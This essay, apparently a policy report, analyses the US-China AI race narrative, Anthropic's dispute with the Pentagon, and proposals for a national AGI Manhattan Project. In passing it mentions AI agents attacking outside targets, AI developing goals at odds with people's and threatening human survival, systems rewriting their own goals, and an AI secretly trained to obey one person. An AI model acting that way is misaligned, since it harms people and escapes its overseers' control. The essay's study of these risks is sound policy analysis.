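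Anthropic's choice also has a practical defence. Foreign intelligence is a large part of what the Pentagon wants AI for, and the Pentagon wouldn't accept even two narrow exceptions, so a broader limit would almost certainly have ended the talks sooner. But this also shows how the interests of non-citizens drop out, because the only limits with any chance of success were those that mattered to American voters.

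The other exception would probably have helped foreigners more, since they are the people an American autonomous weapon is most likely to kill by mistake. But Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI is unreliable, and he said Anthropic wouldn't put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He accepted that such weapons might later prove critical to national defence.

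Anthropic does sometimes protect foreigners from their own governments. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic says it banned every account tied to the government surveillance operations it had uncovered. Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform on other models. The company's position therefore seems closer to a rule that no government may use Claude to spy on its own population en masse than to indifference to everyone outside America. That rule gives Malians some protection from their own government but none from the American one.

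Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction that month. She wrote that her court had to decide only whether the government had broken the law by punishing the company, not which uses of AI are safe. In August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless", as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports. A second case, over a separate designation, was still pending. Anthropic's executives said the blacklisting could cost it billions of dollars. The company's willingness to risk that loss is good evidence that its commitment to Americans' civil liberties was sincere, but not that it was equally concerned about people abroad.

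Hegseth had objected that the president and "the American people alone" should determine the future of the armed forces, not unelected technology executives. He had a point about the executives, but neither side was arguing for the people whom American forces might watch or attack. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, EFF, an American digital rights group, complains that private contract negotiations are deciding how much privacy people have, and calls on Congress to act. Its criticism also focuses on surveillance of US persons. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot* says Europeans are in a weaker position than Americans because their own political systems have had little influence on the debate.

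Irion proposes that other governments demand protection while they still have something to bargain with. She wants the European Union to insist that its citizens' data receive the same safeguards as Americans' data, and she wants binding international privacy rules for all states that use AI. This would give foreigners rights against the American government without giving them votes, much as Saunders proposes. But Washington would have to agree, and it would have less reason to do so the further ahead it was in AI.

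## Who promotes the race with China, and whether China is racing

The case for building superintelligence quickly depends on the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach AGI first and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. If the claim is false, Americans are accepting the dangers of a race for no good reason. Some critics also argue that the people who spread the claim are causing the race they warn of.

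### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

That argument borrows from securitization theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed with colleagues in the 1990s. They wanted to explain why governments treat some dangers as ordinary problems and others as threats to survival. In their account, someone with authority declares that something people value, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence, and proposes an emergency measure to save it. This works only if the relevant audience agrees. People who agree then permit things they would normally refuse, such as detention without trial.

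The number of deaths doesn't determine which dangers get this treatment. Gideon Futerman, who writes about AI governance, imagines a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but it might well bomb a missile site that had killed five.

A government can securitize a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so proof that American officials have securitized AI wouldn't show that China is harmless.

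In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears applied the theory to dangers that threaten everyone. He contrasted leaders' calls for each state to secure its own nation, which usually mean military strength and deterrence, with calls for all states to secure humanity, which usually mean mutual restraint and some limits on sovereignty. Sears looked at ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. Where the great powers failed to deal with a danger, he found that talk of national survival had prevailed over talk of human survival. After 1945, for instance, American and Soviet leaders came to fear losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons. He counted the ozone hole among the partial successes.

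Ten cases can't show which way the causation runs. Governments may already distrust each other, and that distrust could explain both their talk of national survival and the failure. The ozone hole was also much easier to fix, since replacing some chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans didn't leave any country open to attack.

### Futerman's critique of Aschenbrenner

Soon after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* appeared in 2024, Futerman used Sears's thesis to criticize it. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three described a race with China. Aschenbrenner worries most that China or another adversary will steal American models just before they begin to improve themselves. He hopes that American values will benefit everyone, so Futerman accepts that he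 isn't a simple nationalist. But Futerman thinks this hope would lead to the same policies as nationalism, as it often did in the Cold War.

His more ambitious claim is that texts like Aschenbrenner's help create the race they describe. Aschenbrenner himself says that building superintelligence costs more than all but a few organisations could pay. If only a huge state-backed programme can afford it, a government has to believe that national survival is at stake before it will spend the money. Aschenbrenner's short timeline would then depend partly on officials believing essays like his.

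Futerman also doubts Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use part of it for safety. Officials who have mobilised a country for survival don't easily relax once they are ahead, and they are often wrong about whether they are in a race at all. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after the German project had failed, and it later feared a Soviet missile lead that didn't exist.

Commenters on Futerman's article disagreed about Aschenbrenner. One accepted much of his evidence and his timeline, but thought he had flattered his readers as members of a small, well-informed elite and had written the essays to make their predictions come true. Another thought the arguments were badly made and false. A third defended Aschenbrenner, saying that his claims were factual, that anyone who thought them wrong should explain why, and that there was nothing improper about making them if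 they were true.

This defence is right about claims that don't depend on what officials believe, such as how fast AI improves with more computing power. It is weaker for the claim that governments will race, because officials' beliefs are one of the causes of a race. A warning could still be justified if China was going to race anyway.

Futerman has little evidence that the essays changed what governments did. According to Transformer, the key ideas, including imminent AGI and decisive strategic advantage, spread in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Biden had imposed his first big restrictions on chip exports a month earlier. Aschenbrenner's essays came after both, so they probably strengthened a belief that many officials already held.

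### The companies that make the argument

The most detailed evidence on who promotes the race narrative is *When the chips are down*, an unpublished paper from April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and three co-authors. An article in Transformer on how Silicon Valley persuaded Washington to accept that narrative draws heavily on the paper. One co-author wrote the article and another edits Transformer, so the paper and the article count as one piece of evidence.

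Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that Transformer lists among the influences on Biden's policy towards China. Transformer names these groups and describes their role, even though its funding gives readers some reason to suspect it would go easy on them. It is harsher about the companies and investors close to Trump.

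Most of the evidence consists of individual cases. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The following year, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned the Senate that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

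In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its head argued that separate state laws would let China surge ahead.

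OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal. Some of the links are plausible. China is building power stations quickly, for example, so American data centres may need more electricity to compete. The link is harder to make for copyright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that OpenAI opposes rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying they would damage America's chances against China. That could be true, but a company that trains its models on other people's books and articles would want to avoid those rules even without competition from China.

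Companies that sell to the armed forces gain more directly. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest will win. His company received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the fusion of economic and security aims "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them support from their own government and perhaps from others.

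These cases are good evidence that companies cite China to get things they would want anyway. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers traced uses of the narrative without comparing them with lobbying campaigns that never mentioned China. They also don't show that lawmakers would otherwise have decided differently. Altman's statement at the 2017 meeting comes closest to a lie, but the evidence that it was one is a single unnamed official's opinion, and Altman may have believed what he said.

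Companies also use the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic says that America must restrict chip exports to stay ahead of China, whereas Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them. A legislator who agrees that America is in a race with China therefore still has very little basis for choosing between the two policies.

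### Whether officials believe it

According to Axios reporters quoted by Transformer, every background conversation with Biden's senior advisers came back to China, and the advisers said that every move was calculated to keep China from getting ahead. That they said this in private suggests the race wasn't only a sales pitch. Officials can mislead reporters in background conversations too, but these statements fit the administration's policy, which cost American chipmakers sales. He and Heeks likewise trace the "AI cold war" framing largely to officials and policy commentators who consider AI vital to national security.

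This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Common Dreams that the China threat is just a performance. The article cites polls, including one in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, to show why the industry needs an excuse. These polls are evidence only of a motive.

The Trump administration's beliefs are harder to infer from its conduct. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that it has repeatedly loosened controls on capable chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They think this suggests that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as though it were racing. Even if such sales keep China dependent on American chips, the administration is applying the idea of a race selectively when it cites the race to oppose regulation at home but allows chip sales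 to China.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how industry's arguments reach lawmakers by analysing six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. They included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach classified each witness by the interest they represented and grouped passages from the hearings into themes. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. She calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

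One of Leach's examples is Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects fake media. He warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Another is Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, who worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthens democracy. Leach argues that this way of talking closes off criticism, because a proposal for stricter rules begins to look un-American.

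Leach gives examples instead of counts, so her study doesn't show how common each belief was, and she did the coding herself from a strongly critical view of the industry. She writes that ten of sixteen witnesses represented industry, but her total is 21 witnesses. Ten of 21 would be just under half. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, where a race to AGI was unlikely to come up. Her examples also illustrate the democracy-versus-autocracy framing more than the race narrative. Coons, for instance, was asking what values AI should promote, which is a reasonable question for a senator even if nobody is racing.

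Talk of a race with China has spread well beyond industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 where the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win. Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", the paper's most telling example of a compromise.

By late 2026, however, some of the companies were asking for more than that. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Altman and Amodei both said their companies had slowed internal development, and that Amodei had proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. An executive who mentioned China only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose such a limit.

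### The case that China isn't racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He argues that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted the story almost alone, and that it could become self-fulfilling. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race that does exist is mostly between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't deny that China cares about AI, but in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

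A country can compete in AI without trying to build AGI, and its companies can try to build AGI without the government seeking to dominate the world with it. The race narrative is true only if the government wants dominance, or at least wants to get AGI first.

China's official plans give the critics some support. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to get industries to use AI to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which gave any one country permanent control.

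The usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic than the English. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for general AI, thinks true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. If he is right, American companies and Chinese laboratories are working toward different goals.

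Spending also suggests that China is not racing. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. American companies together were spending hundreds of billions on data centres. Transformer also finds no concerted effort by the Chinese government to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led attempt to build AGI at scale would probably require.

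The comparison between Zhipu and OpenAI is selective, since Zhipu is much smaller than Alibaba or Tencent. *The three main doctrines* describes the race as a fiction, but the same pages cite a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for investment. Although the money may not all be spent, and supporting an AI industry doesn't necessarily mean building AGI, the state can find large sums if it wants to.

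Low spending may also reflect what China can buy more than what its leaders want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that China's approach suits a country with a strong industrial base and plenty of specialised data. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so relying entirely on scale wouldn't make sense for them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also attributes China's different direction to constraints on its industry and to the government's priorities. If the constraints matter more, Chinese priorities could change quickly once advanced chips become plentiful.

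### The case that it is

Statements by Chinese leaders also give the race narrative some support. In 2018 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Communist Party's leadership that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes that there are two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers.

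The newest evidence suggests that Chinese companies have become more ambitious. In November 2026, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. But the blogger's impression was that Chinese companies took AGI seriously and superintelligence much less so. If so, they would be less likely to expect a decisive strategic advantage, even if they were doing the research that might produce one.

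Senior Chinese figures also rejected the American calls to slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "Development is paramount", the Free Press Journal reports. This shows that China wouldn't automatically follow an American slowdown, as Amodei had feared. It is much weaker evidence that China is racing for dominance, because a government might refuse to slow down simply to protect economic growth. Gao did support restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals.

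China's leaders seem to take the dangers seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says policymakers there were preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers had warned about. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion instead of a change in policy. But it makes the absence of AGI from the AI+ Initiative less reassuring, since people close to the top of the Party are now thinking about something very like superintelligence.

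The small gap between Chinese and American models, which ChinaTalk estimates at six to seven months, is harder to interpret. It suggests a close race, but companies can also stay close behind a leader by copying its methods, without trying to overtake it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the general pattern. Critics of the race narrative could make a similar mistake if they treat one cautious plan as proof of what the whole government intends.

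Official secrecy is the main reason to be unsure whether China is racing. China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns, and a government planning a secret programme wouldn't announce it in a five-year plan. But Rendall and colleagues don't see the level of secrecy and technology control that characterised the nuclear arms race. A programme big enough to overtake American companies would also need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so China would find it difficult to hide the data centres completely, or for as long as it could hide its intentions.

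The critics are probably right that, at least until early 2026, the Chinese government wasn't running a crash programme to reach AGI first. They are less convincing when they imply that China isn't competing. Graylin makes a better version of their case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that competition with China is real but that the picture of a decisive race to AGI is incomplete. The evidence from late 2026 is more mixed, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can be confident about what it will do next.

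### If China responds now

If China started racing in 2027, American officials couldn't ignore it, even if the race narrative had been false in 2017 and 2024. The premise that an autocracy would take the lead if democracies held back would then be true, even if American companies had helped to make it true. Critics who had been right about the past would need a plan for dealing with a rival that was now racing.

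Even if China were racing, its reasons for starting would matter. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race takes hold. This would be a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself prompt others to respond in kind. If China raced mainly because it feared American dominance, Washington might slow it down by giving up the pursuit of dominance and accepting limits that Beijing could check. If China raced because AI had become too valuable to neglect, such reassurance would be much less effective, although both countries could still want protection against losing control of AI.

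Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that, according to one Chinese participant at a meeting there, the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for Chinese people who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that the rhetoric changed the Chinese government's plans.

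American actions have probably influenced China more than American words. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a snowball effect in which the United States tightens its technology controls, China retaliates, and each becomes more aggressive. Rhodium fears that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Chip controls would have given China a reason to build its own chip supply even if nobody in Washington had spoken of a race, so it is difficult to say how much of any Chinese response was caused by talk of a race.

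China doesn't have to respond by racing, either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes Chinese leaders as open to sharing what they have learned about governing AI, and says the competition narrative has made cooperation unthinkable to many Americans in the industry and government. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting gave little more detail. The two governments had already announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, but by December it was unclear whether it was working. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested that the two governments begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report, something they could do even while competing.

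If China does speed up, Americans who believed in the race all along will probably feel vindicated and want an even bigger lead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei has said that the lead should be as large as possible, which doesn't specify when it would be large enough. The American government could say in advance what size of lead would justify a slowdown, and ask people with no stake in the AI industry to measure the lead. If the government reached its target and then raised it, this would be good evidence that China wasn't the real reason for its haste.

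## Proposals for a national AGI Manhattan Project

People who believe the race narrative disagree about whether private companies should run the American side of the race. An AGI Manhattan Project would be a national programme, funded or run by the state, to reach AGI before rivals. It is named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The name has become popular enough that politicians also use it for programmes that have little to do with AGI.

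### The commission's recommendation

The most official proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI.

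The commission wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and Congress to fund them. Congress normally sets spending one year at a time, so a longer contract would let a company build data centres with less fear that the next budget would cancel the order.

It also wanted the defense secretary to give items the AI industry needs a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American suppliers must fill first. If chips were scarce, the programme could get them before commercial customers did.

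The recommendation doesn't specify a budget, an agency to run the programme or any safety requirements. All 12 commissioners voted for the report and agreed that this was among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations, but the report is nearly 800 pages long, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

The evidence is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's full report. The commission cites China's 2017 plan, an estimated $150 billion or more of state-led investment in chips since 2014, and a target of raising computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. But it found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic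 chips, and thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale by itself with current technology. The U.S. lead in models looked less secure. InformationWeek's *The New Cold War* quotes the commission's view that the gap between the two countries' best models was "quickly closing".

This is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but not that it was trying to build AGI first. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report mentions AGI only where it recommends that America race to build it. He also lists technical mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3". These mistakes suggest that the commission had little expertise in the technology it wanted to mobilise the country to build, though they don't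 refute its recommendation.

A defender could say that the programme would be justified even without a Chinese rival, because AGI would be valuable to whoever had it first. That would be a reason to build AGI, but not to accept the extra danger of building it in a hurry.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (March 2026) still uses the commission's 2024 definition of AGI. But it mainly warns that China could gain an advantage from the data its factories produce as they adopt AI, even if American controls on chips succeed. A crash programme to reach AGI wouldn't do much to prevent that advantage unless AGI arrived soon and made such data less important.

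### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

Aschenbrenner's version is much more detailed, and he presents it mainly as a forecast. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that the American government will take charge of superintelligence whether or not people think it should, because no government would leave such a powerful weapon to a start-up. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. The cause might be an AI that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American laboratories. He expected the project to then begin between late 2026 and 2028 and produce superintelligence by 2030.

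That period has only just begun, so it is too early to say he was wrong. But one of his possible triggers has nearly happened. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets in 2026, Amodei responded by proposing that companies slow down together under outside supervision, rather than hand their work to the state.

Aschenbrenner thinks the project could look like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the government, the cloud companies and the AI laboratories in a joint venture. He doesn't expect the army to employ AI researchers directly. The laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and he suggests the Senate should confirm the key officials.

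The project would be public knowledge, but its research would be secret. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. The government would also guard the data centres. Aschenbrenner thinks this security is necessary because a spy who copied the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have a copy of the superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to set up and secure such a programme, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

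Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but he also calls the project the only sane option. The two claims need different support. Preparing for a good government takeover makes sense if a takeover really is inevitable, even for someone who would rather avoid it. Otherwise, calling it inevitable may make it more likely, much as Futerman fears that talk of a race helps to start one.

### The Genesis Mission

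President Trump invoked the Manhattan Project a year after the commission did. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order he signed on 24 November, says America's challenges require a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It also describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI.

But the Genesis Mission is a programme to use AI in science, and the order never mentions AGI. It requires the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, then use them to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and try to show the platform working on one of them within 270 days (by August 2026). According to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, the aim is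 to double American scientific productivity in ten years.

The order doesn't name a sum either, and it makes the main deadline subject to available funding. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials nonetheless compared the mission in scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that combining AI and science makes sense but that the comparison doesn't fit.

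CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* treats it as telling that Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, a programme to build a bomb, rather than to Apollo or the Human Genome Project. The comparison shows how officials wanted people to think about AI, and it may affect how China interprets the mission, but it doesn't change what the Energy Department has to do.

The mission could become useful to an AGI programme, because the order calls for computers that can train large models and for partnerships with leading AI companies. To turn the mission into an AGI programme, the government would have to make AGI the goal, pay for far more computing power, and either take over the companies' most advanced research or compete with it. The order does none of these things, so despite its ambitious name, the mission is closer to a research programme than to what the commission or Aschenbrenner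 proposed.

### How well the wartime comparison fits

The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product at their peaks. That share would be about $100 billion a year today, roughly the yearly investment committed to OpenAI's Stargate. Aschenbrenner expects "trillions" from Congress. If Congress spent $1 trillion in one year, that would be about 4% of gross domestic product, or ten times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

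Private companies can already spend as much on AI as the government spent on the bomb, relative to the size of the economy. Atomic research had no comparable private funding. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, initially got $6,000 from the government and waited months for it. The Manhattan Project created an effort that would hardly have existed otherwise, whereas an AGI project would mostly take over or speed up an existing one. The case for an AGI project therefore depends less on money than on what only a state can provide, such as legal powers and protection from foreign spies.

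An AGI project would also be harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the wartime project, and he doesn't want to repeat that. Full secrecy would be impossible anyway, because the companies advertise their models and everyone can see their data centres. An AGI project could hide its algorithms and weights, which a rival would want most. But the Manhattan Project tried to protect its designs too, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed them to the Soviet Union. Concentrating the work at a single secure site makes theft harder, but it also means that one well-placed spy can take nearly everything.

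The physicists also knew what they were trying to build. They could test a bomb by seeing whether it exploded with enormous force, as they did in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. The commission's definition of AGI provides no such test. It describes systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but also describes them as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. Lovely asks which standard the programme is supposed to meet. Officials could declare success early under the first, or keep requesting money for years under the second.

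The comparison with the Manhattan Project is most useful as a warning about what happens when the rival turns out to be far behind. American and British scientists at first reasonably feared that Hitler would get the bomb before them, and they couldn't know how little progress Germany had made. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined because of that fear and left after learning late in 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt. By his later account, he had already been shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its main purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

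Nearly everyone else stayed on the Manhattan Project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the scientists went on to test the bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Some of the scientists now hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan sooner. But Japan wasn't close to having a bomb, so the race that had justified the project was over. By then the project had its own factories, staff and leaders, and the government had found other uses for the bomb.

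An AGI project could avoid this charge if its founders said in advance what evidence about China would lead them to slow down or stop. The commission asks for no such condition. In a comment reprinted in Obsolete, the blogger Gwern asks what a country would even do with AGI in the year or so before its rivals built their own. Aschenbrenner proposes using the lead to set and enforce limits on everyone else's superintelligence, but the commission doesn't say what America should do once it has AGI.

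### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares a single project with several competing ones. Forethought calls it a rough note and stresses how uncertain the question is. Its best guess is that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good. It disagrees with Aschenbrenner about security, who should be in charge, and how a longer lead would affect safety.

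Security may be the best argument for a single national project. There would be fewer systems to defend, and American intelligence agencies could concentrate on them. Forethought accepts that the model weights would probably be harder to steal, but expects China to try harder and sooner to steal them. If so, merging the companies' projects would do more to keep the weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the most resources and would have the strongest motive. Forethought also thinks the government could protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

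Aschenbrenner argues that leaving superintelligence to company executives is dangerous because they might use it to overthrow the government. He would rather trust the constitutional limits on the government, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. He says the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

He has a strong case that executives shouldn't answer only to themselves. But laws can restrain executives without merging their companies, and a merger would remove some of the restraints on the government. Rival companies employ people who understand the technology well enough to notice if someone has secretly trained an AI to obey one person. A single project would leave fewer such people outside it, and the president would be closer to the project's system than to any private company's. Forethought asks what would stop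 the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough. The question has become harder to answer since 2024 because, according to V-Dem, limits on the American president weakened sharply in 2025.

A single project could also pool the West's chips and extend its lead over China, which would give it more time to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner wants. Forethought agrees that going faster now could allow more time later, but only if China doesn't speed up in response. Suppose that American companies are 24 months from AGI and China is seven months behind them, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of the current gap. Suppose also that merging saves either country six months. The other numbers in the table are invented.

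| Case | Months until American AGI | Months until Chinese AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American projects | 24 | 31 | 7 |
| One American project, no Chinese response | 18 | 31 | 13 |
| China also merges its projects | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| China merges, and bureaucracy costs America three months | 21 | 25 | 4 |

Supporters of a merger hope for the second case. In the third, America has the same lead as before, but both countries reach AGI six months sooner, so safety researchers everywhere have less time. Forethought thinks China would probably respond, and China might also try to slow the American project down. Even in the second case, somebody has to decide to use the extra time, and Forethought, like Futerman, doubts that a government mobilised to beat China would do so.

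One project would at least end the race among American companies, which can also lead them to neglect safety. Forethought thinks regulation could achieve much of the same benefit, and that competition sometimes helps, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and want to seem more responsible than their rivals. This is plausible, but Forethought admits that good rules for such a new technology are hard to write. A simpler argument for having fewer projects is that each additional one is another chance for someone to build a system that nobody can control.

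How much that matters depends on how likely such a system is. Forethought's paper puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, and acknowledges that many others think it is higher. Someone who thought it was 50% could accept everything the paper says about the concentration of power and still prefer one project, if it would slow development down. Someone more worried about a president with unchecked power should prefer several. Disagreements about centralising are therefore often about which disaster is more likely.

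Forethought doesn't accept that a merger is inevitable. As training becomes more expensive, there will probably be fewer companies at the frontier, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two. The government could also be closely involved through contracts without owning everything. It could stop one company from getting too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model.

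There are compromises between a single project and several. A central project might train only the most capable models and test them for safety, then let private companies adapt and sell versions nearly as good. Or several companies might need a central body's permission before training a much more powerful system. Either would probably be better than a badly run version of one project or several. Forethought thinks the quality of the design matters more than the number of projects, which seems right because most of the dangers it describes come from a lack of outside checks.

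### Whom the system would serve

None of these proposals includes a rule for what the finished system should do when Americans' interests conflict with other people's. The commission comes closest in the letter accompanying its report, where it hopes to help guide policies that "advance American interests and values". In the recommendation itself, it asks for "U.S. AGI leadership". An official who took these statements as instructions would probably build an AI that put Americans first, though the commission never says it should.

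The Genesis order says more explicitly that the government will harness the revolution in computing "for the benefit of our Nation". This goal favours the United States, but in a science programme it may do foreigners little harm, because a new battery or a better drug can help people everywhere. The same wording would matter much more in the charter of a project to build superintelligence.

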